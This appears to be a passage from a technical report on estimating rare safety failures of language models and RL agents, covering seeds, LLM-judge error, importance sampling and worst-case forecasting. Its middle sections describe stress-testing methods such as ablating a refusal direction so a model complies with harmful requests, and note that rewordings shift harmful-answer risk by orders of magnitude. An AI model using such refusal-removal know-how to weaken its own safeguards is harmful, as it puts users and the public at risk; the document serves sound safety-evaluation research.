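A repeatable result is easier to check, but it is still only one sample. Suppose only the eight answers that began differently in the Thinking Machines experiment had been unsafe. A server with ordinary batching would then fail 0.8% of the time. The version that always adds in the same order would give the same answer every time, so its measured failure rate would be either 0% or 100%.

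The same applies to sampled answers. By the 3/n rule, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 prompts with no failures. If a tester happens to pick a seed that produces such a clean run, repeating the test with that seed will reproduce the result every time. A developer who tries 20 seeds has a 63% chance of finding at least one clean run to report.

Fixing the seed doesn't bias the result if the tester picks the seed in advance and uses it once. The result becomes biased when a developer keeps adjusting a model and rerunning the test with the same seed, because some changes will reduce failures only for those random draws. Using a new seed for the final test guards against this, just as running new episodes does after choosing a checkpoint.

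Some software restarts the random-number generator from the same seed for every prompt, so the first token of every answer depends on the same random draw. In the extreme case, where 1,000 prompts all have the same 2% chance of an unsafe opening word, either all of them fail in a given run or none do. The average over many seeds is still 2%, but a single run is almost useless for estimating that rate. Giving each prompt its own seed, such as 42 plus the prompt's number, fixes this and keeps the test repeatable.

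Fixing the traffic in MetaDrive had a similar drawback, because every agent drove the same 50 scenarios with the same vehicles. If those scenarios happened to be easier than most, every agent's measured catastrophe rate would be too low, and training more agents would not correct it.

### Sharing seeds between two systems

Shared seeds are most useful for comparing agents. If two agents face the same episodes, an unusually hard set raises both failure rates, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

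If agent A fails in 10% of 1,000 episodes and agent B fails in 8% of a separate 1,000, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. If both agents instead run the same 1,000 episodes, they might both fail in 7% of them, with only A failing in 3% and only B in 1%. Only the episodes where one agent fails and the other doesn't affect the difference, so its standard error falls to 0.6 points. Getting the same precision from separate episodes would take about four times as many.

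The benefit of fixing the seed depends on how much the two systems fail in the same places. It is usually large when one system is a small update to the other, and there is none if their failures are unrelated.

Sharing training seeds is much less likely to help. Tetteh and Fleming trained both of their methods with the same ten seeds in the Hard setting, but the seeds that led to many catastrophes under one method did not do so under the other. The correlation between the paired rates was about −0.3, so treating the agents as pairs rather than as separate groups raises the standard error of the difference from 5.0 points to 5.7. Pairing probably didn't help because a seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers, and the two methods soon use those numbers in different situations.

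When comparing two versions of a language model, most of the noise reduction comes from giving both the same prompts. Using the same sampling seed can also help when the versions assign nearly the same probabilities to tokens, because they will often draw the same ones. Once one token differs, the two answers continue from different text, and the shared seed no longer keeps them similar.

Sharing seeds between agents also requires a simulator whose randomness is controlled by the seed. Bullet Safety-Gym's was not, so Tetteh and Fleming had to compare agents on unrelated episodes there. They ran 200 episodes per agent instead of 50 to recover some of the lost precision.

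## How much of the measured rate comes from the judge?

Even when a test is perfectly repeatable, its result depends on how the tester labels the runs. In a simulator, a short program can usually check whether a car hit a wall. A language model that judges text makes more mistakes, and these affect the measured failure rate.

Let r be the judge's detection rate, the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe. Let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of safe answers that it labels unsafe. If the true failure rate is p, then

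measured rate = p × r + (1 − p) × f.

With a true rate of 0.1%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the measured rate is 0.09% + 0.999%, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times too high. The same judge is much less misleading when failures are common:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged answers that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 92% |
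| 1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 1% |

The judge's errors cancel when the true failure rate is f/(f + 1 − r), which is 9.1% for this judge. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that threshold and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold for scores in general.

When failures are rare, false alarms affect the measured rate far more than missed failures do. Missing every failure in the example would lower the measured rate by only 0.09 points. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues use the same formula in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) to estimate how often Pinterest users see posts that break the platform's rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false-alarm rate of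 0.1% makes about half of all flagged cases false.

Many judges do much worse than that. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge configurations on conversations between people and AI companions and found false-alarm rates of 3% to 90% on the harmless ones. Such conversations are probably harder to judge than a plain refusal. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge of customer transactions handled by AI agents caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. At that detection rate, a measured failure rate of 10% implies a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the false-alarm rate.

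### False alarms over many attempts

False alarms add up over repeated attempts just as real failures do. If every answer from a perfectly safe model has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the judge will flag about 63% of prompts at least once in 100 attempts.

Now suppose the judge's errors are repeatable. It always flags the refusals to the same 1% of prompts, perhaps because they quote an alarming phrase from the request, and never flags the others. The any-failure rate then stays at 1% no matter how many attempts the tester makes.

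Even if a judge is set to always give the same text the same label, its errors may not be repeatable in this sense. The sampled answers differ, so the judge may still flag one in a hundred of them more or less at random.

False alarms can be very rare on ordinary refusals. In the earlier experiment with 10,000 answers per request, the judge labelled at least one of Olmo-3-7B's answers harmful for only 17.9% of requests. If false alarms had been independent and equally likely on every request, their rate could not have been much above one in 50,000 answers.

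### When a judge disagrees with itself

Larsen measured part of the judge's inconsistency using prompts whose five greedy answers were byte-identical. Any difference in the answers' labels must come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The judge accounts for at least those nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0, and possibly more, because the check leaves out every prompt where the text varied. If the judge were as inconsistent on all 876 prompts as it was on those with identical answers, it would produce mixed labels for about 51 of them with Qwen 2.5 but only one or two with Llama. These estimates are rough because prompts with identical answers may not be typical. But the difference between the models means that a tester can't assume a judge's noise on one model applies to another.

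Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from these two models. Keeping only the answers on which both judges agreed lowered the flip rate over all temperatures from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against attributing this 9.3-point difference to judge noise. The filter doesn't remove errors that both judges make, and it can remove real changes in the model's behavior. If a model refuses 18 times and gives two half-helpful answers, the judges may well disagree about those two, and dropping them makes the model look consistent. Fewer answers per prompt also mean fewer chances to see a flip.

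The choice of judge clearly affected the measured failure rate. For the same 35,005 answers, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% as full compliance and Claude labelled 8.3%. Claude gave that label to 940 answers that Llama 70B had labelled as refusals, while the reverse happened six times. Yet the flip rate measured for Llama 3.1 8B was lower with Claude's labels, 27.3% instead of 32%, so a judge that finds more failures does not necessarily find more inconsistency.

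Larsen's Claude judge ran at the provider's default temperature of 1.0 because the code did not set one. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the same omission in a safety-testing tool from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute. The institute describes the tool as a practical implementation of its evaluation guides and has offered it free to the public since September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). The tool called its judge without a temperature or a seed, so the default of 1.0 applied. Over 20 identical runs, some answers near the pass/fail boundary got the less common label up to about half the time.

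Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem but did not remove it. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline answers still changed label, even when Tamba forced the judge to consider only its most probable token. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, so testers who use them as judges can't apply this partial fix.

Because Tamba studied borderline answers, the results don't show how much the failure rate on a whole test would vary. Suppose the judge's label is a coin toss for 50 answers out of 1,000. The failure rate would then have a standard deviation of only 0.35 percentage points between runs. The noise matters more when a decision depends on a few answers, or when a single failure blocks a release.

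Higher judge temperatures can also create false alarms when the judge gives a score and the tester applies a cut-off. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers for flattery and excessive agreement, five times each at three temperatures. The typical spread of scores for one answer rose from 0.07 points at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, though the average scores ranked the answers equally well at all three. If the noise follows a bell curve, an answer two points below the cut-off will cross it about 0.04% of the time with a spread of 0.59 and 2.4% with a spread of 1.01. That would raise the measured failure rate in a test where nearly all answers are safe.

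### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge can give consistent verdicts under one set of instructions and still give a different failure rate when the tester rewords them. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all defining harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behavior. Six versions had the judge assess each claim separately, and the other six had it assess the answer as a whole. Half of each group also described the judge as an expert. Each of the four resulting combinations had three equivalent wordings.

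The judge labelled the same answers every time, one from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests:

| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest gap between equivalent wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
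| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

The gaps in the last column average 10.8 points, but that column uses whichever of the four kinds of instructions had the largest gap for each model. Averaged over all four kinds, the gap is still about 8.7 points. For example, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 20.3% when the judge was instructed to "assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it was instructed to "determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

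Large differences between models persisted when the wording changed, but smaller ones did not. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under some versions and less safe under others.

With all six models combined, the harmful rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. Most of that gap came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the test. Their rate varied by 39.6 points, enough to account for about ten of the 12. The rate for requests about chemical and biological weapons varied by 4.3 points, which is small in absolute terms but not relative to their average rate of 5.5%.

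Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate. The stricter versions may have caught real failures that the others missed, or they may have raised more false alarms.

### What counts as a failure

Judges also differ because testers ask them to find different things. Broadwater had a judge sort answers into several categories, then calculated failure rates under three definitions. These are the results for two models at temperature 0, with 9,000 answers each:

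| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Harmful answers and unclear refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| Harmful answers, unclear refusals and incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

Gemma 3N fails more often than GPT-OSS-20B under every definition of failure, but the ratio between their failure rates changes more than fourfold depending on the definition. The middle definition adds 14.1 percentage points to Gemma's rate and only 0.5 to GPT-OSS-20B's. The broadest definition, which also counts incoherent answers as failures, raises only GPT-OSS-20B's rate because Gemma gave no incoherent answers.

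Unclear refusals are a very broad category under Broadwater's instructions, covering both partial help with a harmful request and safe or ethical advice that never explicitly refuses. Under Zhang's instructions, an answer counts as safe if it redirects the user or gives only general information. Some of Gemma's 14.1% would therefore count as failures in one test and successes in the other, even if neither judge made a mistake.

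How partial answers are counted also affects flip rates. When Larsen counted them as a separate category, 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels across all temperatures. Merging partial answers with full compliance lowered that share to 17.8%, and merging them with refusals lowered it to 11.4%.

Broadwater manually reviewed 100 randomly chosen labels and recommends a further check on the boundary between safe answers and unclear refusals. Even if all 100 labels were correct, the error rate across the full set could still be as high as 3% by the 3/n rule, which is more than GPT-OSS-20B's entire failure rate under the first two definitions.

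### What it costs to reduce the error

A tester can ask the judge to label each answer several times and use the majority label. In Broadwater's test, producing an answer took about 900 tokens, including the prompt, and judging it took another 900. Judging each answer three times would therefore double the total tokens used.

Rejudging only the flagged answers uses far fewer tokens. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, suppose the tester gives each flagged answer two more judgments and keeps the flag if at least one agrees. This adds about 1% to the token count. The measured rate falls from 1.1% to 0.11%, close to the true rate, if the judge's errors are independent, but stays at 1.1% if they are repeatable.

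A different judge or different instructions can catch errors that one judge always repeats. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using several judges or sets of instructions and measuring how well they agree. But requiring two judges to agree before counting a failure also discards real failures that only one of them detects.

People can check the flagged answers instead. In the example, the judge flags 1,089 of 100,000 answers, and 90 of those are real failures. If the people make no mistakes, the measured rate becomes 0.09%. Dobi and colleagues found that labelling with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as using people. If a human label costs ten times as much as a machine label, checking the 1,089 answers adds about 11% to the labelling bill.

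Checking only the flagged answers would miss the ten failures among the 98,911 unflagged answers. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The measured rate would be only slightly too low here, but with a judge that detects only a fifth of failures, it would be 0.02% instead of 0.1%.

The third remedy is to reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

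In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%)/0.89 = 0.1%. The tester estimates r and f by comparing the judge's labels with human ones. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for errors in these estimates.

Suppose a tester estimates the judge's error rates from 100 unsafe and 100 safe answers labeled by people. Even if the test itself is very large, the corrected failure rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. That error is acceptable for a true failure rate of 20%, but it is eleven times a true rate of 0.1%. At that lower rate, if the judge's false-alarm rate is 1% and the tester estimates it as 0.9%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.2%. An estimate of 1.1% makes the corrected rate negative.

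Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 50,000 human labels on safe answers. If people labelled 50,000 random answers and counted the failures, the standard error would be 0.014 points, so the correction is a poor use of human labels when failures are this rare.

The detection rate is also hard to estimate when failures are rare, because a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain only about one failure. Testers can add known unsafe answers to the sample, but the judge may find those easier to recognise than the failures that occur in the test.

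A low detection rate also weakens the evidence from a test with no flagged answers. If the judge raises no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(r × n) instead of 3/n, where n is the number of answers and r is the detection rate. With 3,000 answers and a detection rate of 20%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

Using the same estimates of r and f for several models requires fewer human labels but can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A fails 10% of the time and model B 8%. The judge detects 90% of both models' failures, but its false-alarm rate is 1% on A's answers and 4% on B's. If the tester corrects both results with A's figures, the corrected rates are 10% for A and 11.1% for B.

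Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, r − f, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model to check whether the judge treats the models alike, which reduces the saving.

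## How can rare failures be estimated without millions of runs?

A tester can see more failures by running risky cases more often than they occur in use. This inflates the measured failure rate unless the tester corrects for it, usually with importance sampling.

Suppose one starting state in 100 is hard. The agent fails from hard starts 10% of the time and never fails from the others, so its true failure rate is 0.01 × 10% = 0.1%. A test of 1,000 ordinary runs will include about ten hard starts, and 37% of such tests will have no failures.

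If the tester draws half of the runs from hard starts instead, about 50 will fail. Taken at face value, that is a failure rate of 5%, which is 50 times too high. The tester therefore multiplies each failure by a weight, the share of hard starts in use divided by their share in the test. Here the weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the 50 failures count as one, and one in 1,000 is the true rate:

| 1,000 runs | Ordinary starts | Half from hard starts |
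|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 50 |
| Chance of seeing none | 37% | Almost 0% |
| Unweighted failure rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Weighted failure rate | – | 0.1% |
| Standard error (weighted, if skewed) | 0.1 points | 0.014 points |

It would take more than 50,000 ordinary runs to match the precision of the weighted test.

In general, let P(x) be how often case x occurs in use and Q(x) how often it occurs in the test. With n runs, the estimate is

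(1/n) × the sum of cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. Its average over many tests equals the true rate for any Q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. The choice of Q affects how far a single test is likely to be from that average, and a bad choice can do worse than ordinary sampling.

### Learning from weaker agents

In practice, the tester doesn't know in advance which starts are hard. Uesato and colleagues found a way to learn this in 2018, and later work on rare failures in AI systems builds on theirs. Their humanoid's own falls, about one in 110,000 random starts, were too rare to learn from. But earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often during training, and the records of those falls cost nothing extra to collect. Uesato and colleagues used them in four steps:

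1. They recorded the starting pose of each training episode, whether the agent fell, how far training had progressed and how much noise the agent's actions had at the time.
2. They trained a neural network on the last 200,000 episodes to predict the probability of a fall.
3. They drew random poses and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk.
4. They ran the finished agent from the poses they had kept, then used the known chance of keeping each pose to weight the falls back to their true frequency.

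Because of the square root, a pose that is 100 times as risky as another gets only 10 times as many runs. Uesato and colleagues prove that this is the most efficient split if the predictions are exactly right and the same start can end in either success or failure.

For the simpler task of finding one failure, they drew 10,000 random poses at a time and ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk. They did the same for their racing car, choosing between track shapes instead of poses:

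| Episodes needed | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided | Car, random | Car, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median agent) | 110,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 5 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 510,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, guided testing needed about 3,000 times fewer episodes than unguided testing to find a failure, but only 34 times fewer to estimate the failure rate. The reduction was smaller for the estimate because it needs runs from every kind of start that can fail, while failures can be found by testing the same weakness repeatedly. Estimating the rate was still practical, since guided testing took only about a twentieth as many episodes as training the agent.

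Guided testing also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In a long evaluation with random starts, 36 of the 50 never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. The version chosen using guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If late training removes the old weaknesses but creates a new one, the predictor may rate the dangerous starts as safe, and the test will rarely include them.

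Uesato and colleagues point to some protections. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and the humanoid predictor assigns higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running an ordinary test alongside the guided one and using its result if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when the ordinary test finds no failures, which is when a tester most needs the guided one.

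The humanoid estimates were checked against 20 million ordinary episodes. A tester who needs the method because running that many episodes is impractical can't make the same check.

### Why a missed failure type gives a confident underestimate

Suppose the agent in the opening example has a second weakness that the tester doesn't know about. The agent always fails on one start in 1,000, and these starts are all outside the hard group. This raises the true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

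The tester again draws 500 runs from hard starts and 500 from the rest. There is a 60% chance that none of the second 500 will include the new weakness. If so, the estimate will be about 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.13%. The interval is narrow because the tester calculates the standard error from the failures in the sample, and a failure type that never appeared adds nothing to it.

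If one of these failures appears, its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, about 100 times the weight of the other failures. That single failure raises the estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The average estimate over many tests is still 0.2%, but most individual tests give an estimate that is too low.

Drawing more of the runs from hard starts makes this worse. With 990 of the 1,000 runs from hard starts, the chance of missing the second weakness rises to 99%, while the reported standard error falls to about 0.01 points. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single failure raises the estimate to about 10%. If every run comes from a hard start, no run can reveal the second weakness, and adding runs narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

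*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for language models. The failures a sampler is least likely to draw have the largest weights, so a sample can look most stable when it leaves out the most. Testers often check whether a few runs carry most of the total weight, but this check can reveal a neglected failure type only if the sample contains at least one example of it.

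### Sampling from a less safe model

According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Wu and Hilton formalised the problem for language models. They used importance sampling over prompts to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most probable next token. Angell and colleagues instead keep the prompt fixed and skew the answers.

One method for estimating rare failures alters the model to make it less safe. The average difference between the model's internal activity on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activity along that direction as the model writes makes it refuse less often.

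Each harmful answer then gets a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers 0.01% of the time, the altered model gives them 20% of the time, and the weight is the same for every harmful answer. That weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimated rate is about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, none would be harmful 95% of the time.

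Real answers differ in weight because each answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens would give a weight of about 21,000. Angell and colleagues can limit this compounding by letting the altered model write only the first part of an answer and then switching back to the original, so that every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. They can also mix the two models' token probabilities. They tried different settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one that best matched the original model's own harmful answers.

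These estimates generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They used this method to find that rewording a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest harms. If a request has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 of getting a harmful answer, 10,000 answers will include one harmful one on average, but 37% of the time they will include none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers from the comparison. For the remaining requests with that true probability, the ordinary estimate would be 58% too high on average, so it is not a reliable standard for judging the new method.

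Importance sampling also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. In the example above, 80% of the altered model's answers are refusals, with an average weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 answers, the estimate rises by 1.25/500, or 0.25 percentage points, which is 25 times the true failure rate.

The main assumption is that the altered model gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. Removing the tendency to refuse may make blunt compliance common but leave another failure, such as a harmful answer that begins like a refusal, as rare as before. The estimate is then usually too low. Angell and colleagues also show how to extend the method to models that reason before answering, but the weight would then include a ratio for every token of reasoning.

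### Independent tests and newer methods

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the definition of failure affects an estimate. They used a tiny model that writes children's stories and counted a story as a failure if its toxicity score exceeded a cut-off. For one prompt, the estimator of Angell and colleagues was within about 3% of the reference rate. Liu and colleagues then lowered the cut-off, so that more stories counted as failures, and reused the same samples. The new estimate was 1 in 8,300, which is 58% below the reference rate of 1 in 3,500.

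The sampler had learned to produce the most toxic stories, so it rarely produced the milder ones that the new definition added. A tester could build a new sampler for the new definition, but would first have to notice that the old one did not suit it.

Liu and colleagues' method avoids this problem by drawing every token from the original model. It pauses several times while the model is writing, sorts the unfinished answers into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers have begun to comply with a harmful request. The method might generate 500 continuations from those 10 and 500 from the other 990. Each continuation from the compliant group has a weight of 0.01/500, or 1/50,000, so the group's total weight stays at 1%. After the change of definition, estimates from the best versions of this method were still within about 2%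 of the reference rate.

They also compared the two methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers per estimate. For three kinds of request, Angell and colleagues' estimator was off by 31%, 44% and 129%, and the new method by 14%, 16% and 26%. This comparison is less convincing, partly because two of the three true rates were above 2%, which ordinary sampling can measure well enough. Also, for the kind of request with a true rate of 2.6%, the model meant to be less safe gave harmful answers only 2.3% of the time, so the researchers probably hadn't tuned it well.

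Yang and colleagues trained a model's weights to make it less safe, while discouraging changes that favoured only a few routes to the failure. They tested this on two small models and more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. In their most easily verified tests, with events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training was counted.

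Their estimates are still rough. With 128 answers each from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. The events were also from controlled tests, such as particular tokens appearing, rather than real harms.

Yang and colleagues' method doesn't need examples of the failure, but it does need a signal to guide training towards it. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command. A signal that ignores some routes to the failure is more dangerous than one that is too broad, because the rest of the method can't recover the missing routes, while false positives only waste samples.

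Testers can also split a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. If 10% of answers pass the first of four stages, and 10% of the answers that reach each later stage pass it, the overall probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and a few hundred runs can estimate each stage. *SCARCE* (2026) applies this approach, called subset simulation, to attacks on language models. The tester doesn't have to design a skewed sampler, but does need a way to tell which runs are closer to failure.

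### Learning which questions cause failures

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) skewed the sampling of questions instead of answers. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They tested three models on school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in the blanks gave about 100,000 versions of each problem.

The failures were highly concentrated. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from versions that set one number to 35.

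Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find these patterns automatically. It first fills in every blank at random, then after each round raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. After ten rounds, the sampler favours difficult questions. The final test mixes in 10% to 50% ordinary questions and reweights the results to estimate the failure rate on ordinary questions. With 10% ordinary questions, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how far a single unexpected failure can move the estimate.

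In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer questions than ordinary sampling for the same precision. But the median reduction was only 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and problem that the paper reports at the highest number of votes per question and with 10% ordinary questions. One combination showed no reduction.

The models answered each question several times, and a failure meant a wrong majority answer. Voting matters because it removes random slips and leaves the errors that recur on the same question. The 156-fold saving with 16 votes fell to 2.8-fold with 8 votes and almost nothing with 4. Kim and colleagues expect the method to help less with single answers, which is how most people use a chatbot.

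The method also needs some failures to learn from. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a round of 10,000 random questions has a 90% chance of containing none, which leaves the sampler unchanged. Uesato and colleagues had rejected the cross-entropy method for their humanoid for this reason. Kim and colleagues left out combinations with too few failures, and most of the rates they could estimate precisely were well above 1 in 100,000.

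Even so, the estimates separated models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%, although both were more than 99.9% accurate. It is unknown whether the method would work as well for safety. Harmful requests don't come with a ready-made list of blanks, and a tester who built one could find only failures that depend on what the list included.

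### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Knowing the exact failure probability of every prompt in a test would not reveal the risk from prompts outside it. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk, the highest failure probability among the n queries that a deployed model will receive, from a much smaller test. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values:

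1. Measure the failure probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where "share" is the proportion of queries with at least that score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The forecast score is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

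(The paper prints the formula for ψ(n) with a minus sign before b, which contradicts the line above it.)

The straight line implies a simple pattern. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the highest failure probability shrinks by the same factor. In this example, the exponent falls from 8 to 6 between 100 and 1,000 queries, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 3/4:

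| Queries | Highest failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−6 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−4.5, or 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−2.5, or 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly show no failures here, yet the forecast gives a clear warning.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, were too low 72% of the time.

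Some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones off by more than a factor of ten were off by more than 1,000-fold on average.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate it without sampling answers. This understates the risk, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Sometimes the larger set contained a query that failed more than half the time and the test set did not. The forecast predicted such a query in 75% of these cases.

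Angell and colleagues' estimator can replace the single-sentence measure. Using estimates for 30% of their reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because each request's 25 rewordings were split at random between the two groups, so nearly every request in the larger group also appeared in the smaller one in different words. The larger group was also only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one.

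All these forecasts assume that the riskiest test queries follow the same pattern as the riskiest queries in use. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing it, and a line fitted to the other queries' scores can't predict it. Attacks invented after the test create the same problem. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while the gap between a typical test and a popular chatbot's traffic is far larger.

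Safety training may not make the forecasts more reliable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that lowering every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the extremes unchanged, so a forecast can still underestimate the worst case. The paper proposes training agents so that results on a small set of tasks better predict the worst result on a large set.

### When the model's weights are unavailable

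The methods in Angell et al. and Yang et al. require access to the model's weights, and the best versions of the method in Liu et al. require access to its internal activity. Outside testers usually have neither kind of access to the largest commercial models, so only the developer could use these methods on them.

An outside tester can still skew the questions, which requires only sending prompts. Another option is to sample many answers to each prompt and extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. Repeated sampling takes more computation than reading probabilities directly, but Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest.

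With or without the weights, an ordinary test gives an upper bound that doesn't depend on having found every failure type. Suppose importance sampling estimates a failure probability of one in a million for a prompt, and 30,000 ordinary answers to the same prompt include no failures. By the 3/n rule, the ordinary test rules out a probability above 1 in 10,000. The failure types the sampler covered may well add up to one in a million, but any it missed could make the true probability up to 100 times higher.
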